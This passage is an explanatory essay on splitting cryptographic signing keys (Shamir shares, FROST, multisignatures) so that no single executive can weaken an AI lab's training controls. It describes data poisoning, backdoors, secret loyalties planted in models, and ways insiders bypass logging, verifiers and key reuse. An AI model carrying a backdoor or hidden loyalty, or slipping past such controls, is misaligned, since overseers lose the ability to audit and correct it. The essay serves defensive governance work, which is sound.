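# Splitting signing keys so that no single executive can disable an AI lab's training controls

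## What would the keys protect, and from whom?

Companies that train large AI models, usually called AI labs, set controls on their own training. Staff review the data, monitoring software runs alongside the job, the systems keep logs, and a named person or committee approves the bigger runs. Since the company sets these training controls itself, the people who run it can usually lift them. Splitting signing keys is one proposed remedy. The lab would configure its systems to accept only training work that carries a valid digital signature, and it would divide the power to make that signature among several people, some of them outside management. No one, including the chief executive, could then approve weaker controls alone. The administrators of the internet's domain name system and many cryptocurrency firms already divide keys this way. The idea remains a proposal for AI training, and no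 lab seems to have shown a public prototype.

Suppose that on a Thursday evening a lab's chief executive tells the head of post-training to fine-tune the company's best model over the weekend, without data review or logging. She says that the data come from a customer who insists on secrecy and that a competitor launches on Tuesday. Perhaps six engineers know enough to object, and all of them report to her through one or two managers.

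Much of the difficulty is that her reasons may be true, and an engineer who refused on principle would often be refusing a harmless order.

### What the order touches

A training run feeds data through a model and adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Pre-training comes first, takes the longest and uses enormous quantities of text. In post-training, engineers shape the model's behavior by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or rewarding it for outputs they prefer. A fine-tuning job can be small enough to finish over a weekend. During training, the lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. A checkpoint can be used as it is, and anyone who has one and enough computing power can start a new run from it.

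Tampering by someone inside the lab would be most effective in post-training. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret modifications to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) compare it with poisoning the public web. An outsider can plant malicious text on websites and hope that it gets past the lab's filters into the pre-training data. Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so an attacker generally needs to be inside the lab. An insider can study the filters and write data to get past them, and Banerjee and Aarne think labs probably vet post-training datasets less strictly anyway. The attacker may also need very little data. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents, roughly two novels' worth of text, were enough to put a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) into models of very different sizes.

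A leader might want to disable data review, because it could catch the poisoned examples, and logging, because later audits rely on the records. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, cites an exercise in which investigators tried to find an objective that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Those with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. A training run without records therefore weakens every later audit. A leader might also want to disable the required approval itself and the monitoring of the AI agents that now do much of the work.

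The keys would have to cover checkpoints as well as jobs, to stop anyone from replacing the finished model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author labels a rough note, recommends that labs keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, audit the trained model for hidden aims, and guarantee that nobody can swap a deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt. In January 2026 the author suspected that the leading labs did only the audits. Without the guarantee against swapping, an attacker would not need to poison the data. It would be easier to fine-tune a copy openly, keep it away from the auditors and substitute it for the audited model.

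### Why an executive is a different kind of insider

Security teams already worry about insiders. They usually have in mind an employee with legitimate access who has a cause or a grievance, or whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited. A company has access limits, monitoring, colleagues, managers and finally the police to protect it from that person.

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because executives control much of this apparatus. They write that senior leaders "often have override authority on security controls". Leaders can also explain unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the internal review that would look into it. In the weekend case, the chief executive can respond to an alert by authorising an exception and citing a customer and a deadline. She also appointed some members of the committee that would hear a complaint.

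The same authors offer Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. In those cases, leaders or people close to them deceived regulators and investors for years, but the cases are little evidence of how often an AI executive would tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders in general as moderately likely. They add that junior engineers have more hands-on access than any executive and attract less notice. Requiring several people to sign would help against these threats too, since a spy who stole one engineer's credentials would have only one of the approvals needed.

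So far, leaders have been restrained mostly by needing other people to carry out their orders. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior American justice officials resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A lab depends on the same kind of refusal, but its staff now have fewer chances to refuse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the labs' own figures. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged, and less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity at the labs reaches dedicated human safety review. Senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about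 misaligned AI agents, meaning agents with aims their developers did not intend, but the figures are also relevant to the weekend order. If agents prepare the data and launch the job, the number of engineers who might object could fall from six to two, or to none.

### Secret loyalty

The most serious thing a leader might do with an unreviewed training run is plant a secret loyalty in the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) defines this as intentionally causing a model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it to operators, auditors or users. The beneficiary could be a state, a corporation or an executive of the lab itself. A narrow loyalty might make the model insert one particular software flaw when given a password. With a broad one, the model would look for chances to help its beneficiary in every conversation and decide for itself how to do so.

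Davidson and colleagues argue that leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems. Executives already have wide power over how their companies work. Once AI systems can do AI research, a chief executive could direct them to build in the loyalty without any human colleague knowing. The first systems with this loyalty could then pass it on to their successors, until copies of them worked in ministries and armies. Outside auditors might miss it because they would have weaker AI systems than the lab, or too little access to the training data.

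This argument, made in 2025, is explicitly about systems much more capable than those of that year. Its proponents judged that secretly inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult then, because it took a great deal of technical work by people who could reveal it. The evidence since then is suggestive but thin. Researchers have trained narrow secret loyalties into openly available models, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that these escaped audits that could only question the model. The nearest thing to an observed case came in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. None of these sources reports a leader planting a loyalty on purpose.

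In a follow-up post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee writes that he is most worried about company leaders and state actors, but he thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, for three reasons. The list of plausible beneficiaries is short, perhaps 25 high-priority people, so auditors can test for each by name. Different labs' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same beneficiary, so they could check one another. And an attacker who uses AI researchers has to instruct them in something close to plain language, so the lab can monitor what its staff type.

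That last defence works well against most employees. It is much weaker against someone who can switch off the record of what she typed, and Banerjee himself says that senior executives can bypass monitoring requirements. Divided keys would help here by making it hard for her to remove the logging, which would do the detecting.

Split keys would obstruct a chief executive who skips data review to meet a launch date as well as one who wants private control of a model. The first kind is more common, so the case for the keys doesn't depend on expecting a coup.

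### Hashes, signatures and a rule of three in five

The cryptography rests on a few standard parts.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns any file, from a one-line note to a checkpoint of several terabytes, into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Davidson and colleagues propose that labs hash a model's weights immediately after training, store the result in several safe places and regularly compare it with the hash of the model in use. This would reveal whether the weights had changed, but not who approved them, because anyone can compute a hash.

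The approval is a digital signature. The signer has a signing key, a very large secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the signing key with the hash of a document to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the signing key signed exactly that document, but cannot feasibly forge a signature from the public key alone.

The protection then depends on who can use the secret number. Many organisations keep theirs in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures internally and never releases the key. An HSM is good protection against theft, but it does little to stop a boss who is entitled to tell its operator to sign.

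Requiring a quorum of signatures stops the chief executive from changing a training job's approved controls alone. Suppose the lab has five keyholders: the chief executive, the head of safety, two independent directors and an outside auditor. Any three must act together to sign, using either separate keys or shares of one key that nobody ever holds whole. Every training job has a manifest, which lists the hash of the dataset, the hash of the starting checkpoint, the compute limit and the controls the job must run under. If three keyholders sign a manifest that contains the line "logging: required" and the chief executive then changes "required" to "off", the edited manifest has a different hash. The existing signatures no longer match it, so she has to collect new ones. She needs two of the other four keyholders to sign with her, so any three of them can stop her by declining. If two keyholders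 lose their keys or fall ill, the remaining three can still sign.

A valid signature on that manifest proves that three keyholders approved this exact list, but not that the data are clean, because a poisoned dataset can be hashed like any other. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model acting as judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even though researchers had told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. Keyholders who rely on a data review will therefore approve any poisoned data that the review missed.

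### Authorising is not enforcing

Suppose the chief executive asks the keyholders to sign a training job and three decline, leaving her without a signature. She then calls an administrator with full rights on the computing cluster, who starts the job by hand with the same data and checkpoint but no logs. The job still runs because the chips don't need a signature to do the computation.

Splitting a signing key prevents one person from signing alone, but it doesn't prevent anyone from running unsigned work. That takes a verifier, which is software or hardware that sits between the job and the machines, checks the signature, and rejects any job that lacks one. Without a verifier, even a flawless five-way key would only record the keyholders' decisions, not enforce them. A verifier also wouldn't constrain the chief executive if its administrators report to her and will replace it when she asks.

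Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise a model's deployment and someone independent to verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. They also want several approvals for changes to datasets and data filters. They note that checking in the middle of a run is harder because the weights change constantly, so there is no stable hash to compare against. The natural places for a check are therefore the start, where there is a manifest, and the end, where there is a checkpoint.

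Signatures without enforcement still have some value. The chief executive cannot pass off her weekend model as an approved one to anyone who checks for the signature, such as the lab's deployment team or a government customer. But if she keeps the model for use inside the company, it may never reach anyone who checks. Davidson and colleagues also point out that technical staff routinely fine-tune models for research, and any of those runs could produce a model that departs from the lab's published rules for its behaviour. A verifier that examined only the large, expensive runs would let the weekend job through.

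## How can a signing key be split so that nobody holds it?

The lab's five keyholders could each have their own key, or they could hold shares of a single key. With separate keys, the verifier counts signatures, while with a single key it checks one ordinary signature. The lab then has to make sure that no person or machine ever has the whole shared key. Cryptographers have had methods for this since the 1990s, and these build on an older, simpler idea.

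### A secret on a line

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With padlocks, they would need at least 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. The lab's three-of-five rule would take a manageable ten locks and six keys each, but the numbers rise steeply as the group grows.

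Shamir used algebra instead. Two points determine a straight line, so a dealer can hide the secret where a line crosses the vertical axis and give each keyholder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two keyholders can draw the line and read off the secret. A single keyholder can't find it, because a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three keyholders can recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so counting starts again at 0 after 16. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. Keyholder 1 gets f(1) = 8, keyholder 2 gets f(2) = 11 and keyholder 3 gets f(3) = 14.

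Suppose keyholder 2 is away and the other two need to recover the secret. The line rises from 8 at x = 1 to 14 at x = 3, or 3 per step, so at x = 0 it is 8 − 3 = 5, which is the secret. Software gets the same answer by multiplying each share by a weight that depends only on who is taking part, then adding the results. For keyholders 1 and 3, the weights are 3/(3 − 1) and 1/(1 − 3), which are 10 and 8 modulo 17. The sum is 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which equals 5 modulo 17.

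Keyholder 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 8 modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If the secret were 12, the slope would be 13, since 12 + 13 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random from all 17, so keyholder 1 has learned nothing about the secret. The possible slopes have to include 0, because otherwise keyholder 1 could rule out 8 as the secret. The arithmetic also has to wrap around at 17, because with ordinary addition of non-negative numbers, a share of 8 would show that the secret was no bigger than 8.

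*How to Share a Secret* defines a threshold scheme as one where enough pieces make the secret easy to compute, but one piece fewer leaves every possible value equally likely, so a faster computer doesn't help. If any three of five pieces should recover the secret, the dealer adds another random number to get the curve f(x) = s + ax + bx², which takes three points to determine. For real keys, the dealer replaces the modulus 17 with a prime of around 76 digits.

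### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir's method protects a signing key in storage but not while it is being used. Suppose three of the five keyholders approve a manifest, and each types a share into a laptop that rebuilds the key and signs. Whoever administers the laptop can copy the key and sign the next manifest alone, and the signature will look normal. The chief executive then needs only one cooperative administrator to get around the keyholders.

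A threshold signature lets a group sign without ever reassembling the key. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for such schemes, defines it as a signature whose signing step is distributed, so that any large enough group, but no smaller one, can jointly produce a valid signature. This works most simply with Schnorr signatures, whose formula uses the key only in a multiplication and an addition.

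Schnorr signatures need a public starting point B on an elliptic curve. Software can easily multiply B by a huge number, but nobody knows a practical way, with today's computers, to get from the result back to the number. If s is the signing key, the public key is PK = s·B. To sign a manifest m, a single signer

1. picks a random number r for this signature only (a nonce) and computes R = r·B;
2. computes the challenge c, which is a hash of R, PK and m;
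3. computes z = r + c·s.

The signature is the pair R and z. The verifier checks that z·B = R + c·PK, which follows from multiplying both sides of step 3 by B.

Shamir's weights let the keyholders sign together without reassembling the key. In the small example, where all arithmetic is modulo 17, keyholder 1's weighted share is 10 × 8 = 12 and keyholder 3's is 8 × 14 = 10. These add up to the secret, 5, but neither keyholder has to show the other their weighted share. Suppose the challenge is 4 and the two pick private nonces 6 and 9. Keyholder 1 sends out 6 + 4 × 12 = 3, and keyholder 3 sends out 9 + 4 × 10 = 15. The two pieces add up to 1. A single signer holding the whole key 5 and the combined nonce 15 would get the same result, because 15 + 4 × 5 is also 1.

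The signature is the same, but the number 5 never appeared on any machine. Someone who sees only the piece 3 can't work out keyholder 1's share without the nonce that masks it.

### Making a key that never had a dealer

The dealer is still a problem because the dealer knew the secret from the start. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with a trusted dealer, who must generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential and delete them after handing out the shares. No keyholder can check that the dealer deleted them. At a lab, the dealer would probably be a machine run by the security team, which works for the chief executive.

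In distributed key generation the keyholders make the key among themselves. Barbaraci and colleagues call this more secure but arguably more complex than using a dealer. Each keyholder acts as dealer for a small secret of their own, and the real key is the sum of the small secrets, which nobody ever adds up. For two in three, again modulo 17:

| | Private line | Sent to keyholder 1 | Sent to keyholder 2 | Sent to keyholder 3 |
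|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholder 1 | 2 + 5x | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Keyholder 2 | 7 + x | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Keyholder 3 | 13 + 14x | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Sum | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Each keyholder adds up their column, which contains the numbers they received and the one they kept, and gets the same share as before. Nobody computes the 5 + 3x in the bottom row, although any two keyholders could, as under any two-in-three rule.

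A dishonest keyholder might send numbers that don't lie on one line, which would leave the others with useless shares. To prevent this, the keyholders can use a check Connolly and colleagues specify for the dealer's version. Keyholder 1 publishes 2·B and 5·B, which hide the 2 and the 5 but still allow arithmetic. Keyholder 2, who received 12, tests whether 12·B equals 2·B plus twice 5·B. Anyone can also add the three published starting values, 2·B, 7·B and 13·B, to get the group's public key, even though no one has ever known the matching secret key.

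A keyholder could also steer the result by waiting to see what the others publish and then adjusting their own contribution. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), a preprint by a researcher at EternaX Labs, uses the same kind of setup for a different sort of secret and lists what it must guarantee. Everyone must fix their random numbers before anyone reveals anything, all must agree on the curves dealt, and at least one contributor must be honest. The FROST specification does not cover dealerless key generation, so a lab would have to choose a protocol for it separately and get that protocol reviewed.

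### The two rounds of FROST

FROST is probably the easiest of these protocols to examine in public, because the Internet Research Task Force published its full specification in June 2024 as RFC 9591. The document is informational and is not a standard.

A Coordinator chooses which keyholders will sign, passes messages between them and adds up their pieces of the signature. The Coordinator holds no secrets, so the lab's own server could fill this role. In this example, the three signers are the head of safety, a director and the auditor, and signer i holds the share sᵢ.

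In round one, each signer picks two fresh random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, keeps them private, and sends the Coordinator the points Dᵢ = dᵢ·B and Eᵢ = eᵢ·B. A signer can do this before seeing any manifest.

In round two, the Coordinator sends every signer the manifest m and the complete list of D and E points. Each signer confirms that their own points are on the list and that the manifest is one they are willing to approve. Their software then computes four things:

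- ρᵢ = a hash of PK, m, the list of points and the signer's number i
- R = the sum of (Dⱼ + ρⱼ·Eⱼ) over all the signers j
- c = a hash of R, PK and m
- zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢc

Here λᵢ is the Shamir weight for this group of signers. Each signer sends only zᵢ back to the Coordinator and deletes dᵢ and eᵢ. The Coordinator adds the zᵢ values to get z and publishes R and z as the signature.

The parts dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ add up to one combined nonce r, and the parts λᵢsᵢ add up to s, so z = r + c·s, as it would for a single signer. With the right curve, existing software that checks the common Ed25519 signatures needs no changes to accept the result.

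FROST adds the factor ρᵢ to earlier designs, which were open to forgery. Because ρᵢ depends on the manifest and on everyone's points, a piece made for one signing session cannot be used in another.

According to Connolly and colleagues, nobody can forge a signature even if the Coordinator and all but one of the required signers are corrupt. If three of five signers are required, a chief executive who controlled the Coordinator, her own share and one colleague's share still could not produce a signature, though she could stop others from signing. Any chosen signer can also block a session by sending invalid data or not answering. The Coordinator can identify invalid data by checking each signer's contribution against that signer's public share, but FROST cannot identify a signer who stays silent, so the surrounding software has to detect this and try a different group of three.

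A keyholder who reuses random numbers in FROST can also reveal their share of the key. In the small example, keyholder 1 used the nonce 6 with the challenge 4 and sent out 3. If keyholder 1 uses 6 again with the challenge 7, the piece is 6 + 7 × 12, or 5 modulo 17. The challenge went up by 3 and the piece went up by 2, so an attacker can work out that the weighted share is 12, the only number modulo 17 that gives 2 when multiplied by 3. Dividing by the weight gives the share itself, 8. In FROST a signer has two random numbers, so the attacker would need three signatures made with the same pair instead of two. A signer's machine could reuse a pair by accident if someone restored it from an old backup that still held the used numbers.

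The protocol guarantees only that three shares took part. Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications check what they are signing, so that participants don't sign arbitrary messages on request. At a lab, each keyholder's device should display the manifest and compute its hash locally, because a keyholder who receives only a hash from the lab's server can't tell whether the manifest includes the logging line.

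### Three designs compared

A multisignature doesn't need this algebra. Each of the five people has a complete, ordinary signing key, and the verifier keeps a list of the five public keys and accepts a manifest with at least three valid signatures. Both designs are already in use. Safe, a widely used kind of cryptocurrency account, uses multisignatures, and companies that hold cryptocurrency for others, such as Fireblocks and BitGo, say they use threshold signing daily.

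In the third design, one HSM holds the complete key and signs only after enough keyholders have inserted their smart cards. The cards unlock the HSM but don't contain the key.

| | Threshold signature | Multisignature | One HSM and a quorum of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the key ever exist whole? | No, if the keyholders generated it without a dealer | There is no joint key; each member's own key is whole but insufficient | Yes, inside the device and in any backup |
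| Does the record show who signed? | Not from the signature; the lab needs a separate log | Yes, each signature identifies its key | Not from the signature; only from device logs or witnesses |
| Can members change? | Yes, by resharing, with the same public key | Yes, by editing the verifier's list | Yes, by reissuing cards |
| Who administers the device? | Each keyholder runs their own; someone runs the Coordinator | Each keyholder runs their own; someone maintains the list | One team runs the device that matters |

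Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, compares these designs by asking whether any participant or trusted component could authorise something alone at any point from setup onward. The single HSM fails this test because an attacker who gains control of its signing function can bypass the quorum, whether the device checks cards or, as in Porechna's version, the approvers' digital signatures. Practical attacks through the programming interfaces of HSMs exist. Cards also don't settle who can reset the device, change the number of cards it requires or restore the key from backup to another device that requires none. At a lab, this is likely to be an administrator whom the chief executive can instruct, unless an outside custodian runs the device.

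The other two designs can fail in a similar way through ordinary office practice. If the lab issues all five laptops and can install software on them remotely, its IT department can take three shares, or three keys, without asking any keyholder. Both designs depend on the devices being independent, so at least three of the keyholders need equipment the lab doesn't manage.

A multisignature looks like the better starting point for a lab. Threshold signatures are most valuable when the verifier accepts only one ordinary signature and can't be changed, as with a Bitcoin payment. A lab writes its own verifier, so it can require three separate signatures. Multisignatures also show who approved a manifest, which matters if the model later turns out to be poisoned. Members can keep their multisignature keys in ordinary HSMs, but the standard firmware of those devices doesn't do the partial calculations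 that threshold signing needs, so threshold key shares tend to end up in software or custom hardware.

A threshold signature still has uses here. Outsiders such as a government customer can check it with standard software and one public key, without tracking the lab's staff changes. It can also hide which three people approved, and some keyholders might want that if they expect pressure. A lab could log the approvals privately, but then it has to protect the log from anyone it might embarrass.

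### When keyholders change

Directors leave and auditors lose contracts, so the shares have to move. Resharing gives new people shares of the same key without rebuilding it.

The simplest case is a refresh among the same people. Each keyholder picks a random line that equals 0 at x = 0 and sends the others their points on it, as in key generation. Everyone then adds what they receive to their existing share. Suppose the lines add up to 4x. The old line 5 + 3x becomes 5 + 7x, and the shares 8, 11 and 14 become 12, 2 and 9. The secret is still 5 and the public key is unchanged.

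To change members, a quorum of the old keyholders each split their own weighted share among the newcomers. In the example, keyholders 1 and 3 would split 12 and 10, and each newcomer would add up their two pieces. Those sums are points on a new line that crosses the axis at 12 + 10, which is again 5 modulo 17. The group can set a new threshold at the same time.

Refreshing the shares protects the key from someone who steals one share this year and another next year, provided that the keyholders refresh between the thefts. For example, an old share of 8 from keyholder 1 and a new share of 9 from keyholder 3 combine to give 16, which is not the key.

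However, the old shares still work with one another. The pair 8 and 14 still gives 5 after the refresh, and will for as long as both numbers exist. Shamir's paper discusses executives joining and leaving a company, and notes that a share is gone only when the departing executive makes it inaccessible even to himself. If a lab replaces its whole board and reshares the key, any three former keyholders who kept their shares can go on signing manifests. The verifier can't distinguish their signatures from the new board's, because the public key is the same. Witnesses and hardware that erases old shares both help, but neither proves that no copy exists elsewhere.

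The only complete remedy is to make a new key and replace the public key in the verifier, which is the component an executive would most like to control. A multisignature requires a change to the verifier sooner because it has no refresh step. A leaked member key stays dangerous until the lab removes its public key from the list, after which the old key is useless, even if its owner kept a copy.

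Three keyholders who can reshare a key can also rebuild it and give it to one person. A chief executive who persuaded three keyholders once could gain permanent sole control. Members of a multisignature could hand over their keys too, unless the keys are stored in HSMs that block export. That protection is another reason to prefer ordinary keys in ordinary HSMs, at least until threshold shares can have it too.

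### Standards and the quantum problem

A lab that wanted an officially standardised threshold signature in 2026 would have to wait. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a call for proposals in January. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for schemes whose output is interchangeable with that of an ordinary, undivided scheme, which for a signature means that existing verifiers accept it. Submitters have to prove security against participants who actively cheat, argue for security against attackers who choose which participants to corrupt as the protocol runs, and discuss how a group recovers after shares are stolen.

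NIST's call for threshold schemes is meant to collect reference material. NIST may make recommendations afterwards, but it hasn't promised a standard in the call. NIST (2026) set out three phases: previews, full packages and public analysis. On its project page, NIST lists 26, 10 and 24 write-ups in three rounds of previews, including one for FROST, and has not yet set a deadline for the full packages. It lists its August 2022 notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft. A lab that uses a multisignature doesn't have to wait for NIST, because multisignatures use existing signature standards.

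Quantum computers make the choice more pressing. FROST, like every Schnorr signature scheme, is secure only while nobody can compute s from PK. A large enough quantum computer could do that, recovering the whole key without any keyholder's involvement. In 2024 NIST standardised two replacements: ML-DSA, which relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. Both standards are for a single signer.

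SLH-DSA is harder to split than ML-DSA. Threshold Schnorr works because the shares add up to the key, and multiplying and adding preserve that relationship, but hashing doesn't. In the small example 12 and 10 add up to 5, but the hashes of 12 and 10 have no useful relation to the hash of 5. Porechna cites a result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that a protocol with no dealer or prepared data must compute the hash jointly to stay secure when most participants cheat, which takes a lot of computing resources. An ML-DSA signer makes random attempts and throws away those that would leak information about the key, and a group has to do that together without leaking anything either. Research teams have published threshold protocols for ML-DSA, and several are in NIST's previews, but Porechna doesn't count them as ready for production.

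For now, AI labs are under only indirect pressure to adopt quantum-resistant signatures. An executive order of June 2026 requires the American government's most important systems to adopt them by the end of 2031 and extends requirements to contractors, which could include labs that sell to the government. A lab with a multisignature could switch by replacing its five keys one at a time, while a lab with a threshold signature would need a new protocol, new shares and a new security review.

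Porechna's dual-gate proposal, published in July 2026, tries to keep some advantages of threshold schemes without dividing a signature. Each keyholder has an ordinary signing key of any type and shares of a stock of one-time secrets. To approve a manifest, a keyholder signs it and uses one share to compute a piece of a "seal", a number that depends on the manifest and the one-time secret. The verifier counts the signatures, checks the shares against commitments recorded at setup, assembles the seal and marks that secret as used. A thief with three stolen signing keys would pass the signature check but fail the seal check, as long as the shares were stored elsewhere.

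The scheme has considerable limits. Standard software doesn't accept the result as a signature, so the scheme helps only where the lab controls the verifier, and the verifier has to run both checks honestly. The protection against stolen keys fails for any one-time secret that the keyholders whose keys were stolen had already used to approve something that never went through, because their shares are then public. How to replace the shares without a gap in service and which tested setup protocol to use are open questions. The evidence is a preprint by one author at a company, with proofs and a demonstration program tested with two-of-three and three-of-five rules.

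The proposal would be most useful against an outside thief. Porechna says that bribing or coercing enough members defeats it and the other designs. A chief executive who persuades three keyholders gets their signatures and their pieces of the seal at the same time.

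## How would a quorum gate training jobs and checkpoints?

A quorum's signature matters only where a machine requires it. A lab could require it before starting a job, loading a checkpoint, or giving a server the key that decrypts the weights. No lab seems to have published a design with all three gates, but software companies already use most of the components.

### One job, from manifest to checkpoint

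Suppose an engineer wants to fine-tune the lab's best model on 40,000 examples of good database queries. She begins with the manifest. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a manifest could record: the version and hash of each dataset, the rules for sampling from it, the training scripts and settings, the exact software libraries, the random seeds and the type of chip. It also lists the run's start and end times and the hashes of its logs and outputs. These don't exist before the job runs, so the lab would need a manifest for approval beforehand and a completion record afterwards. The list doesn't include which checks had to run during training, so the lab would add its required controls, including the logging line.

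Separate signatures on every file would let someone pair approved weights with a different configuration file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this by using one signature to cover a list of hashes for the weights, configuration, datasets and tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model). *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends hashing very large files in pieces so that the work can run in parallel. NVIDIA has used the OMS format for every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Customers can check that nobody altered an NVIDIA model in transit, but the signature comes from one company, without a quorum.

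Assume for now that the keyholders have approved the engineer's manifest. She submits it to the cluster scheduler, the software that decides which machines run which jobs. The closest working precedent for a check at this point is in Borg, Google's scheduler. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (2024) describes how Borg's central controller checks each new job against a policy for the service it belongs to. By default, the code must come from a known place in Google's source repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it, and the job's settings must have gone through the same review. If the job passes, the controller starts it and issues a cryptographic credential that the job uses to identify itself to other systems. The check applies even to employees who have permission to launch jobs.

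The credential is the most useful part for a lab, because the lab could configure the storage that holds its best checkpoints to serve only jobs that have one. An administrator who started a job by hand would then have computing power but no model to train, unless he also controlled the storage.

Once the job is running, the weights keep changing, so there is no stable hash to check, and nobody knows in advance what the next hash should be. Faster hashing wouldn't help, because there would still be no expected hash to compare with the result. Repeating the run wouldn't provide one either, because the same code and data can produce different weights each time, and repeating a large run would cost too much anyway (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*).

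The lab can instead check the environment in which the job runs. Aguirre and Millet, working for the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security, built a prototype around the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in most servers. As the machine boots, the chip records hashes of its firmware and system files. It then produces a certificate linking the training code and data to the finished weights, so an auditor can later confirm which software and data produced them. The prototype covers only fine-tuning on publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that the run introduced no backdoors, but they also write that the project had not addressed poisoned data. The second statement is more reliable.

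The lab could also make the logging service issue a signed receipt every few minutes and have the scheduler halt any job whose receipts stop. Google's system has a weaker safeguard, which checks running jobs against the current policy at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if one doesn't comply.

When the engineer's job saves a checkpoint, the training service hashes the files and signs a record. The record needs at least the hashes of the new checkpoint, its parent and the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. A person would be too slow to sign each checkpoint, and the job should not hold the signing key, because the engineer who writes the training code can make it do almost anything. Google separates its build system from the employees who use it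 for a similar reason.

Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign a model without a permanent key that someone could steal. The training workflow proves its identity, receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and puts the signature in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. The log is meant to expose an insider who releases a model in the company's name without permission, but Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. A lab would probably keep a private log and give the outside keyholders a live copy.

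Software that wants to use the new checkpoint can now trace its ancestry:

1. It hashes the files and compares the result with the signed record.
2. It checks that the signature on the record belongs to the training service.
3. It finds the manifest with the recorded hash and checks its approval.
4. It takes the parent's hash and repeats the process, until it reaches a checkpoint that the keyholders signed directly.

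If any step fails, the software does not load the weights. If the lab discovers in June that a dataset used in March was poisoned, it can use the same records to list every checkpoint that descends from the March run. Sharif has proposed a similar chain in an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body. Each stage in that chain, from the training data to the model's answers, has a signed statement that refers to the one before.

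### Three places for a gate

The gate at job launch catches problems before a run uses any compute, and it applies to runs of every size. But it checks only what goes through the scheduler. Researchers often ask for an interactive session, in which they hold a few machines for a day and type commands as they go. The scheduler can check the session when it opens, but not each small fine-tuning run inside it.

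The ancestry check determines whether a checkpoint can be loaded. It belongs in the software that starts training from a checkpoint and in the software that serves a model to users or to the lab's own agents. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking immediately before the weights go from disk into memory, which leaves little time to swap them after the check. The check also has to cover adapters, small files of adjustments that a server applies on top of a model, because someone could otherwise use one to change the model's behaviour without touching the approved weights.

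Neither gate stops someone from using a copy of the weights on a machine that runs other software. The third gate addresses this by requiring the lab to encrypt every checkpoint as it saves it, so that a stolen copy is unreadable without the key. RAND, the research organisation, recommends encryption and hardware protection for stored weights, though its list of controls doesn't mention requiring several people to release a key. To load the weights under this gate, a server sends the key service the signed manifest and an attestation from its security chip about the software it is running. The service releases the key only if the software is on an approved list and the manifest names that checkpoint.

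The keyholders could hold shares of the decryption key themselves, but then three of them would have to take part whenever a server loaded the model. That could work for an archived model that nobody expects to need soon. For a model in daily use, an HSM would have to release the key automatically under rules the quorum had signed.

The gates stop different things:

| Attempt | Job launch | Checkpoint loading | Key release |
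|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the weekend job without data review or logging | Stops it | Blocks use of the result | Stops it, as the job can't read the starting weights |
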